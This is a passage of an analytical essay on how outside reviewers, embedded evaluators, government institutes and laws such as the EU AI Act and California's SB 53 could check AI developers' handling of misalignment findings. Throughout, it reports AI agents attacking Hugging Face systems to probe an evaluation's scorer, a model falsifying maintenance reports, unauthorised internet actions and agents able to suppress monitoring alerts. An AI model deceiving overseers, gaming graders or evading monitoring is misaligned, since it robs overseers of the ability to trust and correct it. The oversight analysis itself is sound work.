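METR has also begun to investigate incidents. This requires different evidence from reviewing a Risk Report, because an investigator starts from what the model did rather than from the developer's argument. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR says the document covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require, and how investigators should share their conclusions.

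METR published its own report on the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August. It concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The first accounts had suggested that they were trying to steal the answers. The difference matters for predicting the models' behaviour, because hiding the answer key more carefully would do little to stop a model that is trying to work out how it is graded.

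Conclusions about motive need particular care because an independent investigator can repeat Anthropic's July mistake of relying too much on what a model writes about its own beliefs. Replaying the incident with altered evidence is a better test, but outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them the model and the original environment.

Assembling transcripts for METR's investigation of the Anthropic incidents led Anthropic to discover the January incident before METR had published anything.

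Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that developers give it access to models and free computing credits, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can therefore afford to lose a company's credits, but would find access to the company's models much harder to replace.

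### What criticism can do without authority

Published disagreement has had some effect on Anthropic, which corrected the miscounted survey answer, revised two reports while METR was reviewing them, and promised to explain where it stood against its own threshold. Reviewers can also take their conclusions to people who do have authority. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident in September.

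Critics who have seen no internal evidence can sometimes get a developer to respond too. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for telling Congress that its cybersecurity incidents were best understood as a result of "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that this and two other matters could have been handled better. Unlike Calvin, a reviewer with the transcripts could have used them to challenge the letter's claim about the models' goals.

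None of this shows that a reviewer can change a decision the company badly wants to make. METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk estimates in the pilot and again in May, October and November. Those estimates may well have been right, but the reviews have therefore not shown what Anthropic would do if METR told it that a model was too dangerous to use. Apollo's advice came closer to such a warning, and Anthropic responded by repairing the model and judging the repair itself.

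Reviewers may also depend too much on the developer's choice of questions. METR tried another approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote the assessment itself instead of reviewing a developer's, so it could raise a danger that none of the four companies had thought to discuss. It still needed all four to take part.

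### The falsified reports under outside review

METR would probably learn how Anthropic handled the 12 falsified reports from a paragraph in a Risk Report, after Anthropic had already accepted the interpretation that they were an artifact. Under the October terms, METR could point out that Anthropic had not compared the dishonest runs with the 88 honest ones, but it could not make the comparison itself unless the outside laboratory sent it the transcripts. With the kind of access it had in November, METR could ask Anthropic for the data and perhaps for further runs.

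METR might then give an opinion like the one in May, writing that Anthropic had not shown that the artificial setting caused the dishonesty, but that the automatic log checks kept the risk low. With that independent judgement on the record, Anthropic would find it awkward to give the same explanation for its next model. The current model would stay on sale throughout. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can choose whether to consult outside experts, so the finding might receive no outside opinion.

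METR is well suited to this dispute because its staff test models professionally and understand how an evaluation can mislead. They have also had to interpret Anthropic's thresholds, and their technical knowledge helps less with that. An outside reviewer could hire a lawyer for such questions more easily than it could gain the power to enforce its answers.

METR's independence is harder to assess. It takes no fees and has published unwelcome conclusions, but it can do this work only if companies give it access. The field is also small. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. A reviewer that may be asked to judge OpenAI should disclose such ties and keep the people who have them out of the review, though this tie does not make METR's reviews unreliable.

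Outside reviewers publish better reasons than any body inside the companies. The May review shows which claim METR rejected and why it still accepted the conclusion, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows why its board committee delayed two models. But outside review takes time. METR's opinion on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came a month after the report, and its opinion on whether the July models had crossed a threshold came in November. By then Anthropic had released newer models, and any safeguards that the threshold might have required in July would have been almost four months late.

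## Auditors and embedded evaluators, and how independent they are

When METR reviews a Risk Report, it usually works from what Anthropic sends it, after Anthropic has made its decision. An auditor, by contrast, checks a developer against a stated standard or the developer's own commitments. An embedded evaluator has continuing access inside a developer, close to that of an employee, and can look for evidence that the developer didn't think to send. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Both companies have since made agreements with outside organisations, though the access they granted differs a good deal.

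### Auditing the steps and auditing the judgement

Anthropic has committed to a third-party review of its compliance with its policy roughly once a year. It has expressly limited that review to procedure, so the reviewer checks whether the company followed its own steps, not whether its judgement was right.

Suppose Anthropic's staff write in a draft Risk Report that the model falsified 12 reports because it took the scenario for fiction, and the draft then goes through every required step. The explanation is wrong, because the model remarked on the artificial company just as often in the 88 honest runs, but nobody has looked at those. A procedural auditor would ask for the draft, the comments, the approval and the date on which the directors received them. All of these exist, so Anthropic would pass without the auditor needing to open a transcript.

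Procedural audits are still useful. An auditor could discover that executives had withheld a critical comment from the trust, and a company that expects to be asked for the comments is more likely to keep them. Two auditors should also reach the same answer, which makes a failed audit hard to dismiss.

Some procedural rules depend on a judgement, though, which an auditor who checks only procedure cannot review. For example, Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model starts only once the company determines that the model is riskier. Such an auditor can check whether the company met the deadline, but cannot fault it for never making the determination. Nor could an auditor have said whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex without first deciding what "in conjunction with" meant.

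An audit of substance would catch the mistake about the falsified reports if the auditor knew how to look for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, considers auditing a valuable aim but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them.

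Her argument is strong against any auditor who proposes to certify that a developer's overall risk is low. Such a certificate would look like a financial auditor's opinion but have no equivalent of accounting standards behind it. Her argument is weaker against an audit of one disputed finding. Researchers can rerun the test with more realistic materials and see whether the rate of dishonest reports falls, and the result would be informative even while the larger science is immature.

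### What Anthropic has granted

Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in an essay on 12 September. Embedded evaluators would verify that a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. As a small precedent, METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

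Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

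Evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. A dispute about a model's dishonest reports would seldom depend on architecture. Customer data could matter more, because it may contain the most direct evidence of whether the model also falsifies reports in ordinary work.

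Anthropic cannot veto what METR's embedded team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified as long as it does not reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than those for METR's October review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have suppressed entirely. The rest of METR, including researchers working with Anthropic on other projects, cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents those researchers from using what the team learns.

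Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's.

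Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, four weeks before the METR arrangement. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards, assessing alignment and trying to make models misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quoted Anthropic as promising access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. But by mid-October, Anthropic said every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

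### What OpenAI has contracted

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
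| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

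Apollo's assignment covers the questions closest to those in a typical dispute about misalignment. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If Apollo found that strong tests did elicit subversion, OpenAI could reply that the tests had caused it. The agreement lets Apollo publish its conclusion, but OpenAI has not named anyone to settle such a disagreement.

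METR can set its own priorities within the training run and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. A fixed scope is reasonable for a pilot, but the worst problem at a company may well lie outside the run, period or question it agreed to.

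thezvi's main objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's proposal. Transluce may come near it in early 2027. It and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. For disputed findings that is the most important part of the programme, because Transluce could see what happened to an awkward result after the test was over. For now it is only an intention.

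In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's description of what the assessors receive, including source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and discussions with the responsible researchers. Few outsiders had anything like this access a year earlier, but it is still well short of what Altman promised.

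### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can be more independent in some respects than in others. Its independence depends on who pays it, who selects it and whether it has other business with the developer. Once the work begins, it also depends on who controls access and publication, and whether the developer's staff can talk freely.

In a public letter on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Their proposed minimum standard was that frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, and that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

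Accenture probably fails the letter's condition on other business. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* listed it among six large consulting firms in Anthropic's partner network, which ranks members partly by how many customers they have put into production with Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt the model it is supposed to assess, and a finding that Claude falsifies reports would be awkward for its sales staff. This business may be small by Accenture's standards, but the condition concerns significant business, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the evaluation effort alone.

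Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly. This alone does not break the letter's terms, since an auditor can take a fee that does not depend on the result. Anthropic said it funded the work directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would help, because an evaluator that displeased one developer would not lose all its income. Accenture, however, is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, though a small laboratory with one big contract might not be.

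METR is more financially independent. It takes no payment for assessing risk, and Anthropic said it was negotiating for METR to fund the embedded work itself. But METR's social ties are a weakness. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that many METR staff would have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

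That standard would exclude many of the people who know how to do this work, but the objection is reasonable when the evidence could support either conclusion. Friends of Anthropic's researchers may accept an explanation more readily from someone they trust, even if they might not hide a dangerous result. METR was willing to say that Anthropic had not supported its conclusions, which is some evidence against this. METR could reduce the worry further by publishing which team members have such ties and keeping them off findings that involve their friends.

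Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work, so it should not count as a check on how OpenAI rules on findings.

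Whatever the funding, Anthropic and OpenAI selected all of these organisations themselves. Experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. Even a developer that does not pick friendly evaluators can influence them, because it can decline to renew a difficult one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. A larger pool of evaluators would reduce the power of any one of them, but it would also make each easier for a developer to replace.

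### Who controls the evidence and its publication

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. That promise is useful but will be hard for Apollo to enforce. For example, a training record showing that OpenAI had mistakenly rewarded dishonest reports would be unfavourable, but very likely also confidential.

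Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Transluce has less freedom. It cannot tell the public about results from models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those are the models whose misbehaviour outsiders are least likely to discover.

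Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer withhold much of an evaluator's evidence. METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed was done under separate terms from the embedded programme. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

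The embedded team's terms should work better for a finding of misalignment. The falsified reports come from an invented company, and publishing them would not help a rival train a faster model. The explanation for the behaviour is more sensitive because it may involve the training data or the reward scheme. Anthropic could let METR publish that the model lies but require METR to remove the explanation. Readers would then learn that Anthropic had been wrong, but they could not tell whether the next model would have the same fault.

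Reuters reported in October that, in negotiating these rights, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's final terms meet part of that proposal, which suggests that an evaluator with few competitors has some bargaining power.

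### Whether staff can talk

Employees often know which result embarrassed a team, or which test someone quietly dropped. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by WXPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". She objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

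Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. But an employee who wants to report that a manager suppressed a finding is unlikely to want the company to arrange the meeting.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has a sensible purpose, since office rumours are poor evidence and a published error could unfairly harm someone. But it also means that a truthful employee without documents can do little more than tell Apollo where to look.

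In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He took no position on whether that was justified. All three have since described OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer".

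OpenAI could be right about what the three employees disclosed, and the researchers could still be right that outside assessors are allowed to see too little. The company cannot reasonably let every employee decide alone which secrets to share. To judge the dismissals fairly, someone independent would have to compare what the three shared with what the collaboration allowed, and check whether OpenAI had treated similar but less embarrassing disclosures the same way.

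Regardless of who was right, an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside safety project has a reason to say less to Apollo, particularly if the boundary between helpful and improper disclosure is unclear. OpenAI could reduce that fear by promising in writing that it will not discipline anyone for answering an assessor's questions truthfully. The default is more favourable at Anthropic, which has told staff to treat the METR team as colleagues, though how employees behave when the information is damaging will be a better test than that instruction.

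### Proposals for better audits

Research on auditing frontier developers has focused on what outsiders should be able to see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, all of which can make their results less rigorous. They noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

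The three shortages affect a disputed finding differently. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can count false reports but cannot inspect earlier versions to see when the false reporting began. One who lacks information about training may never think to ask whether the model was rewarded for claiming success. One with only a few days might have time to repeat the laboratory's original test but not to build the more realistic version that would settle the dispute. Charnock and colleagues were writing about dangerous capabilities, but evaluators probably need more time to test for tendencies, which appear only in some situations.

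METR's October proposal and the researchers' letter deal with publication and commercial ties. Cotra would put transparency first. She thinks the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement, so other researchers must be able to examine the evidence itself. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about the falsified reports, publishing the 100 transcripts would let several laboratories test both explanations, and nobody would have to accept METR's conclusion on trust. Publishing evidence works well when the scenarios are invented, but it is a poor option when the evidence contains commercial secrets or instructions for an attack.

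A developer could adopt all of these proposals and still reject the auditor's view of a contested judgement. METR asked for interviews, publication and openness about limits, and the letter's conditions would remove certain conflicts of interest. Keeping the auditor's view non-binding may be prudent while the methods are unsettled, because an auditor with a veto and a bad test could also do harm. But a right to a second opinion, or a duty to restrict the model until a rerun is complete, would require much less confidence in the science than a final ruling would.

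### Six people and the comparison with banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside large banks to catch dangerous behaviour early, because a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer does. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Big banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests.

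He is right about auditing the whole company. If six people divided up the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for further incidents and spent one minute on each, each person would need about 670 working years. They will have to use samples and search with AI models, which may miss the same things as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's explanation for its own conduct. METR also cannot easily add people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

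The capacity objection is much weaker for a dispute that has already begun. Somebody has reported a particular behaviour in a particular model, so the team knows where to look. Six people can read 100 transcripts in a few days. They could not handle dozens of disputes at once, so they would need a rule for choosing among them, preferably one that Anthropic does not control.

Gyges made the more serious objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR's team has a desk and permissions that Anthropic granted voluntarily. The comparison with banks is therefore fair about how much the evaluators can see, but misleading about what they can do when the company disagrees with them. Gyges went further and thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to evade real oversight.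 The right to publish without a veto counts against that, because it would be odd for a company to give that right to a critic it wanted only for appearances.

### An embedded team takes up the falsified reports

If the laboratory sent its finding to METR's team at Anthropic, the team could begin before the next Risk Report. It could read how staff came to think the test was artificial, ask them whether anyone had compared the honest runs, and look for similar falsehoods in Anthropic's internal use of the model. If it found a model claiming in real work to have run checks it had skipped, the view that the falsehoods were an artifact of the test would be very hard to defend. The team could then publish that conclusion over Anthropic's objections, but it could not make Anthropic add the automatic log checks or stop selling the model.

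At OpenAI, whether an evaluator could pursue the finding would depend on which model was involved and when. Apollo could pursue it if it fell within the agreed models, periods and questions. METR could do so if the behaviour appeared in the one training run it is examining. A finding about an older model already on the market might fall outside every evaluator's assignment.

An embedded team with METR's terms is the only outside body so far whose access to evidence approaches that of the company's own staff. Its competence has the same strengths and gaps as in METR's earlier reviews. Its independence is mixed, because Anthropic does not pay METR but did choose it and can end the arrangement. It has no power to bind the company. It can work faster than a reviewer who waits for a finished report, since it may hear of a problem the same day staff do, and it can publish fuller reasons than a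 board committee has ever given. For a disputed finding, a procedural auditor does worse on nearly all six tests, because it examines the decision up to a year late and does not assess whether the decision was correct.

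## Government institutes and regulators

METR's team inside Anthropic can publish a conclusion the company dislikes, but only Anthropic's directors or a government can force the company to act on it. Governments have mostly placed the expertise to judge a misalignment finding and the power to enforce that judgement in different bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but cannot order developers to do anything. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model. California can penalise a developer that fails to report an incident, but the reports go to an emergency management office rather than a laboratory.

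### The British and American testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory powers over developers, but they let it test their models by voluntary agreement, sometimes before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also relies on voluntary agreements. Developers have no legal duty to respond to a report from either body.

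The British institute has published more on misalignment. In 2025 a group of its researchers led by Christopher Summerfield wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research into scheming by AI models. They compared this research with experiments from the 1970s that tried to teach language to apes, in which scientists relied on anecdotes and attributed human traits to the animals too readily. Their warning supports the scepticism behind many claims that a finding is an artifact, and the institute has no model to sell. It also reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions on the live internet in August 2026, so it is hard to dismiss as either alarmist or complacent.

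CAISI has concentrated on capabilities and security. It tested GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability, and its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek measured, among other things, how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on them. Hijacking is a different problem from an agent pursuing its own aims.

President Trump extended the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order asks for about a month of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that agencies are to design a framework under which developers may provide that access, and that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.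 A month is long enough to rerun the laboratory's 100 tests several times with different materials, but a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make such reviews compulsory by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. MeriTalk describes the reviews as covering help with serious cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The reviews might therefore not examine lying by a model that misreports its work but offers no special help with any of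 these.

### The European route from a finding to an order

The European Union has the most complete route from a finding to a binding decision. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

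The AI Office would normally first learn of a finding from the developer's own reports. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a July 2025 Code of Practice, which includes loss of control among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to believe that new evidence has materially undermined the reasoning.

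A developer that had relied on its model's honesty would therefore have to consider whether 12 falsified reports in 100 runs undermine its case. But the developer makes that assessment itself, at least at first, and if it sincerely believes the finding is an artifact, it will see no reason for an update.

The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. Falsehoods told inside an invented company would not qualify because they harm nobody. The Hugging Face intrusion is much more likely to qualify, at least for the model that OpenAI had already released.

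Outsiders can pursue a finding even if the developer disputes it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The laboratory could take its transcripts to members of the panel. Because an alert has to identify a risk, the laboratory would need to persuade them that the model tends to lie and explain how false maintenance reports could lead to serious harm across Europe.

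After an alert, the AI Office can demand documents and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code, whereas METR and Apollo have to negotiate for such access. The AI Office's experts could rerun the laboratory's test, giving the Commission its own evidence on whether the finding is an artifact of the test.

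If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can demand that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a dialogue in which the company offers commitments, and the Commission can make those binding. A company that refuses access to the model or ignores a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the fine.

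The Commission has held these powers for only four months, so there is little practice to judge them by. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and it is doubtful how far they cover a model that a developer uses only internally. This gap matters for misalignment because Anthropic's near-term concern about sabotage is mainly about models used inside AI companies.

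### When deception in a test is an incident in California

California's SB 53, the law under which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it falls to 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. An official analysis by the California Assembly sets out four kinds of incident:

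- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

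The last kind counts only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition that the commentary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also quotes. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Deception of the developer is the only item on the list that can cover misalignment before anyone has been hurt, and the exception for evaluations excludes much of the evidence that researchers have. There is a good reason for the exception. Testers deliberately tempt models to deceive, and they learn something useful when a model does. If developers had to report every such case to the state, they would have a reason to run fewer or gentler tests, and important reports could get lost among the rest.

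But the exception in SB 53 does not depend on why the model behaved as it did. In a scientific dispute, a developer that calls a finding an artifact should have to show that the artificial setting produced the behaviour. Under SB 53, it only has to show that the testers designed the evaluation to elicit that behaviour. Even if a rerun with realistic materials gave strong evidence against the artifact reading, the developer would not have to report the finding. California has in effect accepted the artifact reading for a class of tests without requiring evidence in any particular case.

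How far the class extends depends on what "designed to elicit" means. Suppose the laboratory in the test case wanted to measure how well the model maintains software, and noticed the false reports only when it read the logs. It had designed the test to elicit something else, so the exception should not apply. If it had instead given the model a check that could not be completed, to see whether the model would admit failure or lie, that would look much more like an evaluation designed to elicit deception. A test of honesty with no temptation or pressure falls between the two, and a developer and a prosecutor could reasonably disagree about it. In that case, the laboratory's notes on why it ran the test might matter more than the results.

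The developer could also reply that the model deceived the overseers of an invented company, whereas the law covers deception of the developer. Or it could deny that the lies demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, using the usual argument that they are an artifact of the test. The developer makes all of these judgements first, because it decides whether to file a report.

Real incidents fit the definition awkwardly as well. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a loss of control in the everyday sense, but it probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident on that ground because it caused no known deaths or injuries. OpenAI's agents that could suppress monitoring alerts come closer to the clause on deception. OpenAI was using them for work, not testing them for dishonesty, so if they did suppress alerts, the argument would be about how much this raised the risk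 of a catastrophe.

A finding from a designed test can still reach the state another way. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the developer discusses the falsified reports in such an assessment, the office might learn of them, though probably in the developer's words. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so the laboratory could file its own report, an option that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework offers. That report would have to meet the same definition.

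SB 53 gives the office no power to order a change to a model. Its main public output is a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. The Attorney General enforces the law and can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In a lawsuit over a missing report, a judge would make the final decision on whether the test was designed to elicit deception. Courts are used to questions of that sort, but they have much less experience in judging whether a model's dishonesty makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

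### Two federal bills and the same exception

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's exception for evaluations almost word for word but drops the requirement that loss of control cause death or injury. Under that wording, there is a good case that the Hugging Face intrusion would count as an incident, though the bill does not define loss of control. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a much wider exception. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

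| Measure | Behaviour in tests that does not count | Further condition | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The same | The same | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Anything in red-teaming or other structured testing | The developer offers the system to others | 15 days |

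Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill, with its wide exception, would cover an incident like the one that prompted it. A better exception would depend on where the effects occurred. It could still exempt deception that stays inside a sealed test, but any action that reached somebody else's computers would count, whatever the testers had intended.

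The two deadlines also start differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company could not postpone the report simply by continuing to investigate, but it could argue that the evidence that the finding was an artifact would have kept any reasonable person from holding that belief yet.

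### How the FRONTIER Act would divide the judgement

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organizations". The largest developers, roughly those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire one. A verifier would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

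The provision on new information is more useful for a disputed finding. If a verifier decides that its earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives both documents within 21 days after the developer receives the report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a result. In the test case, that could mean requiring the laboratory's experiment to be rerun.

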